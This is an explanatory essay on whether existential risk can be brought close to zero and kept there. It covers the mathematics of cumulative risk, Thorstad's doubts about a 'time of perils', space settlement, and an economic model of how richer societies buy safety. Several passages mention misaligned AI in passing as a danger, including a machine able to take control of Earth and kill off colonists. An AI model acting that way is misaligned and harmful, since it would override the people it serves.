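# Whether the risk of existential catastrophe can be brought close to zero and kept there

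## How risk per century adds up over long periods

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or suffers some other loss as complete and permanent. Much of the writing on it concerns the next few decades, and how likely a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled artificial intelligence is to cause such a loss. If humanity survives this century, each later century will carry some risk too, and ten million or so may pass before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. Humanity is unlikely to have a very long future unless people can bring the risk close to zero and keep it there, because a chance of catastrophe small enough to ignore in any one century adds up to near certainty over enough of them.

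An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), defines the term in nearly the same words. A war that killed 99% of people would not qualify if the survivors' descendants rebuilt what it destroyed. The *per-period risk* is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in a given year or century, if none has happened before. *Cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one over a whole stretch of time, and the *survival probability* is one minus the cumulative risk.

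### Constant risk

Suppose the risk is r in every century. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through the first two is (1 − r) × (1 − r), and for N centuries

survival = (1 − r)^N.

Survival probabilities can be multiplied across periods because the risk in each period is defined as the chance of catastrophe "if none has happened before". This doesn't require the dangers of one century to be independent of those of the next. If a bad century leaves its survivors fragile, the risk in the following century is higher. The formula does make the strong assumption that r never changes. It also treats r as known, and uncertainty about r changes the answer a good deal over long periods.

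| Risk per century | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 0.005% | ≈ 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% | ≈ 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | > 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | > 99.99% | > 99.99% | 99.99% | 90% |

One in a thousand per century sounds comfortable. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with such risks, gave it as a rough ceiling on natural dangers such as asteroids, since humanity has already come through some 2,000 centuries of them. At that rate the chance of lasting a million years is about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. An even chance of a million years requires a risk of about 7 in 100,000 per century, and an even chance of a billion years about 7 in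 100 million. (The rule is to divide 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, by the number of centuries.)

Published estimates of the present risk are far higher than these levels. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites Ord's estimate of one in six for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100 from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. Both are more than two million times as high as 7 in 100 million. They are judgments about this century and don't forecast the risk in later ones.

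Time need not come in centuries. The *hazard rate* is per-period risk expressed as a continuous rate, usually written δ, and the survival probability at time t depends on the area under its curve up to that time:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

With a constant hazard rate, this is ordinary exponential decay, and for small risks it agrees almost exactly with the century-by-century formula. Confusing the units causes larger errors than choosing one formula over the other. In one of their simulations, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, to match a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. That is 9.5% a century, and a world that stayed at that rate would have a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years. At 0.1% a century, it would have the same chance of surviving a million years. Their term "cumulative risk" can also mislead, because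 it refers to the area under the hazard curve, which can exceed one and is not a probability.

Under a constant hazard rate, a civilisation's expected future lifetime never changes, so one that is a million years old has the same prospects as a new one. Anders Sandberg makes this point in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an internal paper of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that applies actuaries' survival curves to humanity. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that extinction rates within a family of organisms stay constant over time. Sandberg concludes that natural species do roughly follow the exponential survival pattern that a constant rate produces, though some fossil data depart from it. Among foraminifera, which are single-celled marine organisms, one study put the chance of extinction at 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old and 0.17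 for one forty million years old. It is less clear that humanity fits the pattern, because it keeps inventing new ways to harm itself, and Sandberg thought that nobody knew enough to make a sensible mortality table for it.

### What an unlimited future requires

If the risk varies, with r₁ in the first century, r₂ in the second and so on, each below one, then the chance of surviving for ever is the infinite product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…. By a standard theorem, this product is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

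Tóth (2013) proves this in *Homework sheet 4*, the worked solutions to a university course in probability, by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a small risk p, the logarithm of 1 − p lies between −p and −2p. The logarithm of the survival probability therefore falls by at least the total of the risks and, apart from a finite number of large ones, by at most twice that total. If the total is finite, the logarithm levels off and the survival probability stays above zero. If the total grows without limit, the logarithm falls without limit and the survival probability approaches zero.

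Whether the risks per century have a finite sum depends only on the distant centuries. A finite number of very dangerous early centuries lowers the chance of long-term survival, but they can't by themselves reduce it to zero unless catastrophe is certain in one of them. A finite run of safe centuries doesn't help if the later risks add up without limit. The risk can also rise in some centuries, as long as the sum over all centuries is finite.

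Catastrophe is still certain in the long run if the risk per century falls towards zero too slowly. For example, if the risk in century n is 1/(n + 1), it is a half in the first century, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. The chance of surviving N centuries is then ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × N/(N + 1), which simplifies to 1/(N + 1). The risk is under 1% by the hundredth century and keeps falling, but the chance of survival still approaches zero because the sum ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit.

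If the risk in century n is 1/(n + 1)² instead of 1/(n + 1), the risks in the first three centuries are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and the chance of surviving N centuries is (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)). That chance is 75% after the first century and about 55% after the tenth, and it never falls below one half. If the risk instead starts at 20% and halves every century, the risks add up to 40%, and the chance of survival levels off at about 65%. More than half of the eventual drop in that chance comes in the first century.

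Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if the hazard rate in continuous time falls in proportion to 1/t^κ, surviving forever is possible only when κ is greater than 1. In the 1/(n + 1) case, risk would decline in each of the first thousand centuries, but catastrophe would still be certain eventually. A record of falling risk, however long, therefore cannot establish that risk is falling fast enough, because that depends on future centuries.

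The same condition applies when dangers and safeguards both grow over time. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate is a level of danger that grows like (1 + t)^k, divided by (1 + t)² to reflect improving safety measures. If k is below 1, the area under the hazard curve is finite and there is some chance of surviving indefinitely. Once danger grows at least in proportion to time (k ≥ 1), the area is infinite and the probability of surviving indefinitely is zero.

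### A future with an end date

Humanity can have a long future even if risk does not keep falling for ever. The finite-sum condition applies to a future without end, and for any finite period a small enough constant risk is sufficient. A constant risk of 1 in 100 million per century makes catastrophe certain eventually, but leaves a 90% chance of lasting a billion years. The path that starts at 20% and halves every century meets the condition for unlimited survival, but has only a 65% chance of lasting that long. A civilisation can therefore meet the condition for unlimited survival and still fall short of a target set for a finite period, or the reverse.

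The obvious choice of horizon is Earth's habitable lifetime, which the brightening Sun will end. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) describe how estimates of the time left for photosynthetic life rose from 100 million years, in a simple climate model of 1982, to at least 900 million in a better model ten years later. Their own three-dimensional simulations put the end of plant life between 1.35 and 1.87 billion years from now, depending on how quickly the weathering of rock removes carbon dioxide from the air and how little of the gas plants can live on. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) tests a simpler model against the effects in its title and also finds that a lifespan of more than about a billion years is very likely.

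The differences hardly matter here. An even chance of lasting 100 million years requires a risk of about 7 in 10 million per century, and an even chance of lasting 1.84 billion years requires a risk of just under 4 in 100 million. Both are far below any estimate of the risk today.

A more serious difficulty is that the horizon may move. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) examines enormous engineering projects that would keep Earth liveable after it is no longer in the Sun's habitable zone. The case for doing so is that most of any future civilisation may have nowhere comparable to go. Each doubling of the horizon halves the constant risk that a civilisation can tolerate. If it can keep extending the horizon without limit, no constant risk above zero is low enough, and the finite-sum condition applies after all.

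### Risks of waiting and risks of change

The cause of a risk matters because some dangers grow with the time people spend exposed to them and others do not. A *state risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. This example comes from *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A *transition risk* arises once, when the world moves from one condition to another, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest case, and it credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

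On a logarithmic plot of survival probability over time, a constant state risk appears as a steady downward slope and a transition risk as a sudden drop. A transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe multiplies the survival probability at every later date by 0.9. This reduction is the same whether the transition happens next year or in a thousand years, provided that the delay changes neither the danger of the transition nor the hazard rate afterwards. A state risk of 10% a century multiplies the survival probability by 0.9 every century. Sandberg therefore recommends reducing state risks as early as possible, and suggests delaying, perhaps indefinitely, any transition that would leave them unchanged. A dangerous transition that lowers state risk is worth making sooner, provided that hurrying does not make it more dangerous.

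Halting technological progress does not protect against a state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology stopped permanently at a level that carried any hazard, catastrophe would eventually be certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but people would then relive the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the following hundred years. If this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

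Transition risk, by contrast, arises only when a society attempts something new. Ten transitions at 1% risk each leave about a 90% chance of survival, but an endless series at 1% each leaves no chance. To have any chance of surviving all its transitions, a society must either stop making them at some point or reduce the risk of each new one fast enough that the risks add up to a finite sum, the same condition that applies to risk per century.

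Some dangers involve both state risk and transition risk. The EA Forum entry argues that most of the total risk today must come from transitions, because man-made risks make up by far the larger share and tend to be transition risks, while natural risks tend to be state risks. Nuclear weapons complicate this argument. Their invention was a transition that humanity survived, but the arsenals have been a state risk ever since.

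A state risk that nobody can remove sets a *risk floor*, a positive level that the risk per period never falls below. Any floor, however low, rules out surviving forever, because the same positive number added up endlessly has no finite sum. Over a finite period, the chance of survival depends on how high the floor is. Natural disasters may set such a floor, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave them out of their survival probability. They cite an estimate, based on the record of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that the natural hazard rate is below 1 in 870,000 a year. If the rate were exactly that and nobody did anything to lower it, the chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years would be slightly less than one in three. The true rate may be much lower.

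Given the published estimates of existential risk for this century, hope for a very long future depends on some version of the *time of perils hypothesis*, the view that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low if humanity survives. Humanity would then have reached *existential security*, a lasting state of negligible existential risk.

Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% in each of the next two centuries and then drops. Humanity has a 64% chance of surviving those two centuries, and its chance of lasting much longer depends on the *post-peril risk*, the risk per century after the drop. If that risk is 1 in 100 million, the overall chance of surviving a billion years is still 58%. If it is 1 in 10,000, which most people would call very safe, the overall chance of surviving a million years is 24%, and the chance of surviving a billion is practically zero.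 Thorstad, who uses models of this kind to estimate the value of preventing catastrophe, regards the drop in risk as a questionable empirical assumption.

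## The sceptical case: no good reason to expect a lasting fall in risk

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) examines two beliefs that are often held together. Existential risk pessimism is the belief that the risk this century is very high, for example 20%. The astronomical value thesis is the belief that the best available ways of reducing the risk are worth vastly more than, say, work against poverty. Thorstad argues that pessimism weakens the thesis unless risk will soon fall a very long way and stay low. Most people think pessimism supports the thesis, because a large danger deserves more effort than a small one. Thorstad looks for reasons to expect a large, lasting fall in risk and finds none persuasive.

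Thorstad's claim about value is separate from his doubts about a lasting fall in risk, and only the doubts bear directly on whether lasting safety is achievable. The value models are still useful because they show how far risk would have to fall, and how soon. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument his opponents' view that people should maximise expected value and that future lives count, so a pessimist cannot avoid the result by rejecting his ethics.

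### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad takes his Simple Model from Ord. Every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The chance of completing century i is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% this comes to 4v, and at 0.1% to 999v. Since each completed century adds exactly v, humanity can expect to complete 4 centuries at the higher risk and 999 at the lower.

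Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and changes nothing afterwards. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything that follows, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The value of a given proportional cut in this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it starts at 20% or 2%, and removing it altogether is worth one century. When risk is high, the same proportional cut prevents more catastrophes, but each survival is worth less because another catastrophe will probably follow soon, and the two effects cancel exactly.

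It may seem fairer to compare cuts of equal absolute size, since going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. But that comparison is even worse for the pessimist, because cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting a 2% risk by one point is worth half a century.

### Growth, and cuts that last

Later centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives, in which case a constant v undervalues them. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, a cut of f in this century's risk is worth fv/r. If it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is then worth half of the present century in the first case and 4.5 present centuries in the second. Thorstad also considers growth with the cube of time, which might describe settlers spreading through space in all directions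 at a fixed speed, and finds that the cut is worth 60.5 present centuries. At a risk of 0.2%, a 10% cut is worth 50, about 50,000 and about 75 million present centuries in the three cases, so growth strengthens the case for reducing risk mainly for those who think that risk is already low.

Exponential growth would overturn the result. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future becomes infinite once each century is worth 25% more than the last, which requires growth of only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad replies that such growth cannot go on forever. If income per person started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

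He is right about that, but growth could be very rapid for a while and then level off. A commenter proposed this on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's 2022 EA Forum post presenting the argument, and suggested that the eventual plateau might be more than a billion times the present level. Thorstad replied that he had not explicitly considered that shape. A high enough plateau would make his value figures far too low. But it would not lengthen humanity's expected survival, which at a constant risk of 20% per century is four more completed centuries.

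A cut in risk that lasts for ever does change survival. If an action reduces risk by the fraction f in every century, the Simple Model makes it worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% per century, humanity can expect to complete four centuries. Permanently cutting that risk by 10%, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of the present century. Permanently cutting it by 90%, to 2%, raises the expected number to 49, a gain worth 45 centuries. Thorstad argues that this gain is hardly astronomical. Even if the risk stayed at 2%, humanity would have only about a 13% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

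### A short peril and a very safe aftermath

In Thorstad's version of the time of perils hypothesis, risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops for good to a post-peril risk, which he writes as r_l. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

The first term covers the perilous centuries and cannot exceed fv. In the second term, fr is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining perilous ones, and the last factor is the value of the safe world after them. For the total to be very large, the perilous period must be short and the risk after it must be very low.

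With r at 20%, the formula gives these values for a 10% cut in this century's risk, in units of the present century:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The prose of the paper's penultimate draft gives 160 for two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 1 in 1,000. The draft's own table and the formula both give 16.)

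Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if she survives. The first should put great effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

The lowest post-peril risk in his table is 1 in 10,000 a century, which is much too high for a future of a billion years. At 1 in 100 million, the same 10% cut is worth 1.6 million centuries if the peril lasts two centuries, about 29,000 if it lasts twenty and about 36 if it lasts fifty. A safe enough aftermath can therefore make up for a fairly long peril in the calculation of value, but it doesn't improve the odds of surviving the peril. At a risk of 20% a century, only about one civilisation in 70,000 would get through fifty perilous centuries.

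### Growing wiser

Thorstad next asks why risk should fall. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has given people new means of destroying themselves. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain what will bring the new dangers under control.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named the time of perils, thought that humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise. Ord takes up this idea in *The Precipice* (2020), treating humanity as a single agent in its infancy that could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. A group can have properties that its members lack, so humanity as a whole might become more patient even if the average person did not.

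Thorstad complains that neither of them explains why these virtues should grow, or how their growth would quickly and enormously reduce risk. He considers two of the virtues, unity and patience. Unity would lead governments to protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's population would then be acting for at most twenty times as many people, so he infers that unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to it. Patience would require governments to make great sacrifices for people in the far future. Some countries have appointed commissioners for future generations, and such reforms do some good, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

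The calculation about unity is weaker than it looks. The constituency of a government representing 1% of the world's people would grow a hundredfold. More importantly, the figure measures how much more a government would care about survival, and risk need not fall in the same proportion. Two rivals may each want to end an arms race but continue it only because neither trusts the other. If they united, they could stop, even if they cared no more about survival than before.

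The effects of several moderate improvements could also multiply. Five separate changes that each cut the risk by a factor of twenty would together reduce it from 20% to about 6 in 100 million per century, low enough to give humanity a better than even chance of surviving a billion years. Thorstad allows that some combination of virtues might be enough. He says that nobody has made the argument in detail, and he seems to be right. Anyone making it would have to identify the five changes, show that each is as large as claimed, and show that they do not all reduce the same part of the risk.

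A better reply is that safety may not depend on virtue. The commenter under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* observed that engineers routinely reduce failure rates by factors as large as the ones Thorstad finds incredible, and thought that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to break than an aeroplane. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry quotes a 2022 list by the researcher Carl Shulman of developments that he expects to bring the risk close to zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The list includes immunity to natural disasters through wealth and technology, and cheap and ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilisation, none of which requires people to become wiser.

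Shulman names mechanisms, which partly answers Thorstad's complaint about missing detail. But Shulman gives each one only a line or so and doesn't estimate how much danger it would leave. A list of defences against known dangers also doesn't address Thorstad's opening worry that stronger technology will bring new dangers.

### Spreading out

Sagan also thought that every civilisation must become spacefaring to survive, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended the idea at length. If people lived on several planets, a catastrophe on one would spare the others, so ending humanity would take an unlikely series of separate disasters.

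Thorstad agrees that settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But natural dangers make up very little of the total risk. Ord puts them at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole, so removing them would lower the total from 16.67% to about 16.66%. Settlements might also help against extreme climate change, where Ord puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. Pessimists worry much more about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Thorstad thinks a machine able to take control of Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to another planet.

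Ćirković answers that, if nothing travels faster than light, the distance between stars would give settlements around them years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from one to another. Thorstad replies that humanity won't be spread over many light years for many millennia, which is too late for a pessimist whose argument requires the period of high risk to be short.

This reply settles less about the factual question than about the value of acting now. A fall in risk five thousand years from now would still be a lasting fall, provided humanity survived until then. The chance of surviving that long is negligible if the risk is 20% a century, but about 60% if it is 1% a century. Space settlement can therefore be part of a plausible path to safety for someone who thinks the present risk is moderate, but it offers almost nothing to someone who thinks the risk is 20% a century and will stay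 there until the settlers have left.

Spreading people across many settlements would make extinction much less likely if the settlements failed independently. Suppose that eleven settlements each have a 20% chance of dying out in any century, and that survivors always resettle the lost ones. All eleven would die out in the same century only about twice in 100 million centuries. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues more generally that extinction should get harder as the number of people grows, because every independent group is another chance of survival. But the commenter adds that more people would mean more risk if any one group acquired the means to destroy all the others. Thorstad also cites critics of space settlement who argue that it could itself cause wars.

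### The arguments he leaves aside

Thorstad thinks more highly of an economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety, but he objects that it attributes the danger to consumption, whereas pessimists attribute it to technology. In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says the questions this raises are too difficult for one paper.

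That is a large omission. Shulman's list relies on well-behaved AI to block threats from misaligned AI, and on AI police systems that could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If AI can do these things, risk could fall without growth in wisdom or settlements in space, and *High risk, low reward* gives no argument that it can't.

Thorstad has since taken up AI more directly. *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, covers his research on AI safety and on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The singularity is the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. Someone who rejects this idea has less reason to expect either a sudden takeover or a sudden rescue by a machine. But the argument in the footnote could survive without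 a singularity, because people could gradually build a stable order policed by AI.

### Small cuts over a very long time

Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives in total. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would be worth at least as much as 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this reduction sounds small but is not, because it must lower the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Otherwise it would not save all those future lives.

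To see what that involves, he asks how low the risk per century must be for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting ten million centuries. The condition is

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8,

and its solution is a risk of about 1.84 in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, which would give a chance about ten times as high as the one he asks for.) From a starting point of 20%, risk would have to fall by a factor of more than 100,000, and stay there, to give humanity one chance in 100 million.

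The calculation assumes that risk is the same in every century. One reader of Thorstad's forum version of the argument, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, preferred a two-stage model, in which a risky period is followed by a separate chance of long survival. Thorstad acknowledged in reply that Bostrom meant a further reduction of 10^-8 from wherever cumulative risk stands today. The threshold does not show how hard that reduction would be to achieve. A tiny cut this century would be enough if risk is about to fall to almost nothing, but no cut this century would come close to achieving it if risk will stay at 20%. The calculation shows how much Bostrom's figure depends on a lasting fall in risk, but it gives no reason to think that such a fall won't happen.

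The second mistake that Thorstad describes is to look at one danger and forget the rest. Total risk can approach zero only if the risk from every serious danger does. Suppose that the total risk is 20% a century and that biological catastrophes account for two of those percentage points. Ending biological risk for ever would raise the number of centuries that humanity can expect to complete from 4 to about 4.6.

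Thorstad's argument about relations between generations is more worrying, because it gives a positive reason to doubt that low risk would last. A few careless generations can undo the work of many careful ones. If the goal is an average risk of one in a million per century and the present century runs a risk of one in ten, then 100,000 later centuries would have to run no risk at all to compensate. Each generation bears only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, most of which falls on people not yet born, and people are often impatient and only moderately altruistic. No generation can do much to monitor its successors, or to punish them if they stop making sacrifices for safety. These problems would apply even to a civilisation that had already reached existential security.

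### Unsupported or improbable

Thorstad has stated his conclusion about the time of perils hypothesis more strongly in some places than in others. His 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls the hypothesis "probably false". The 2023 paper that followed it, *High risk, low reward*, says only that the hypothesis is not well supported and that the arguments for it are inconclusive. In a guest post summarising the 2023 paper for an Oxford ethics blog, he calls the hypothesis unlikely to be true.

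Thorstad's arguments support only the moderate version. He shows that the appeals to wisdom and to space settlement fall well short of the drop in risk that a pessimist needs. A lasting fall might still come about in some other way, even if nobody has argued for it well. His conclusion about value requires a stronger claim. Suppose there is a 1% chance that two centuries of peril will give way to a risk of 1 in 100 million. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth at least 16,000 centuries. To keep the value modest, Thorstad has to hold that the chance of such a fall is tiny.

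One commenter on Thorstad's forum series reasoned in this way, and still thought the value very large after dividing it by 20 to allow for doubt about the model. Replying to a different reader, who preferred the two-stage picture, Thorstad complained that effective altruists are sometimes very quick to assign probabilities to models, and added that "assignments of probability are not arguments, but rather statements in need of argument." That is a fair criticism of people who say 1% or 10% without giving an argument, but it applies equally to those who say one in a million and to the prediction that risk will stay at 20% a century.

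Another commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that the hypothesis is no stranger than its rivals. Risk cannot always have been high, or humanity would not be here, so anyone who thinks it is high now already accepts one surprising jump. The commenter saw no reason to think that a later fall is far less likely than risk staying high.

A critic replied that there are many other patterns, including steady trends, random drift and long oscillations, and that most of them leave risk high for a long time after it has jumped. A short peril followed by very low risk is only one way risk could fall. The first commenter conceded that oscillation was a serious omission, but still doubted that such general considerations could justify odds of 100,000 to one against the hypothesis. That seems right, and the hypothesis could still be anything from quite likely to very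 unlikely.

The first commenter compared humanity with people who have survived a dangerous illness or a shooting. Their risk of death often returns to roughly what it was before, and it hardly ever drops far below that. By this comparison, we should expect risk after a time of perils to return to its old background level. If Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 per century is about right for natural dangers, surviving a billion years at that level would still be almost impossible. For an even chance of lasting that long, risk would have to stay more than a thousand times lower than it was before anyone invented dangerous technology.

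## The economic case: richer societies buy more safety

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad counts one economic argument among the best reasons to believe in a time of perils. Poor people accept danger for higher income, while rich people will pay a great deal to stay alive. If whole societies behave the same way, risk should rise while new technology makes people richer and more dangerous, then fall once they are rich enough to give up income for safety. The argument doesn't require people to become wiser or more patient. Economists call this pattern of a rise and then a fall as incomes grow a Kuznets curve, and pollution is the usual example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive such a curve for existential risk.

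### The planner's choice

Let A be the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they took no precautions. It grows at a constant rate g. People consume a fraction x of that amount and give up the rest for safety, so consumption is C = Ax. They might pay for pandemic detection, for example, or ban a profitable but risky way of producing something. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

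The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard. The exponent α describes how quickly the hazard grows with technology if x stays the same. When α is 1, doubling technology doubles the hazard. The exponent β describes how strongly sacrifice reduces the hazard. When β is 2, halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, to allow for the possibility that technology has made the world more dangerous, and that β is above 1, so that safety spending has diminishing returns. Since x equals C/A, the hazard can be written as δ̄ A^(α−β) C^β. If β is greater than α, as they also assume, a society that holds its consumption constant and puts all further gains into safety becomes steadily safer. Otherwise, the hazard can fall only if people consume less and less.

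A planner chooses x at every date to maximise expected utility, discounting the future at a rate ρ. The utility of consumption is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

or log C when γ is 1. The parameter γ is the curvature of utility: doubling someone's consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ. The units are such that life at C = 1 is only just worth living.

At low levels of technology the planner gives up nothing, because consumption is precious and the future isn't worth much yet. The hazard therefore rises along with technology. Beyond a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to give up consumption, and chooses x so that the benefit of consuming slightly more exactly equals the harm from the extra hazard:

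C^(1−γ) = βδv.

Here v is the value the planner places on the future of civilisation. Rearranging gives the hazard rate the planner will tolerate, δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv).

### Why the curvature must exceed one

If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(γ − 1), however much people consume. A very rich society therefore gains almost nothing from consuming more, but it would still lose its whole future in an existential catastrophe. The value of the future levels off while consumption keeps growing exponentially, so the hazard falls exponentially. The area under the hazard curve is therefore finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

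If γ is below 1, utility has no upper bound, and the value of the future grows as fast as C^(1−γ). The two cancel, so the hazard settles at a constant level above zero.

When γ is exactly 1, C^(1−γ) equals 1 whatever people consume. The logarithm of exponentially growing consumption rises linearly, so v grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow to meet the finite-sum condition. Long-run survival under optimal policy is therefore possible only if γ is greater than 1.

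Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics and cite several studies that support a value above 1. These estimates come from the choices of people with ordinary modern incomes, but the result requires the same curvature at incomes far higher than anyone has experienced. The discount rate matters much less. It affects the level of the hazard, but any positive rate allows survival when γ is above 1, so even a fairly impatient planner would eventually buy almost complete safety. This partly answers Thorstad's worry that voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

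### A simulated world

Trammell and Aschenbrenner run the model with these settings:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | discount rate | 2% a year |
| γ | curvature of utility | 1.5 |
| g | growth of technology | 2% a year |
| A at the start | technology in year 0 | 2 |
| α | effect of technology on the hazard | 1 |
| β | effect of consuming a larger share | 2 |
| δ̄ | scale of the danger | 0.00012 |

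Year 0 can stand for 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 for the present. On that dating, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would let the world skip ten years of hazard, raising that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

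Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the three hazard parameters to match Stern's figure for today's risk and to make the rise and fall easy to see on a graph, so the 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

In the simulation, the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, which halves it roughly every 170 years. A thousand years after the peak, it would still be about 0.25% a century. Thorstad's pessimist needs a short period of peril followed by very low risk, but with these parameters the period of peril lasts for many centuries.

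### Stopping and slowing down

Permanent stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe in this model because people stop getting richer, so the planner makes the same sacrifice for safety every year and the hazard never falls. If growth in the simulated world stopped today, its expected survival time would be about another thousand years.

Slow growth can be fatal too. If technology grows in proportion to t^k instead of exponentially, survival requires k to be greater than (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)). With the simulation's settings the threshold is 5. (The paper prints α − β in place of β − α, which would make the threshold negative.)

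2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on a newer version of the paper, goes too far in treating this as a case against technological pauses in general. A ten-year pause in the simulated world would lower the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, about as much as a ten-year leap would raise it. But the pause would be worthwhile if people used the time to cut all later hazard by as little as 3%.

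The case against stopping also depends on existing technology being dangerous. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumed the opposite in a 2016 model that he compared to Russian roulette. In the model, each advance carries some chance of catastrophe, and a world that stops advancing is perfectly safe. If γ is above 1, the best plan is to advance to a certain level and then stop for good. For example, if γ is 2 and every 2.7-fold advance carries roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe, it is best to stop at 11 times the consumption at which life is barely worth living.

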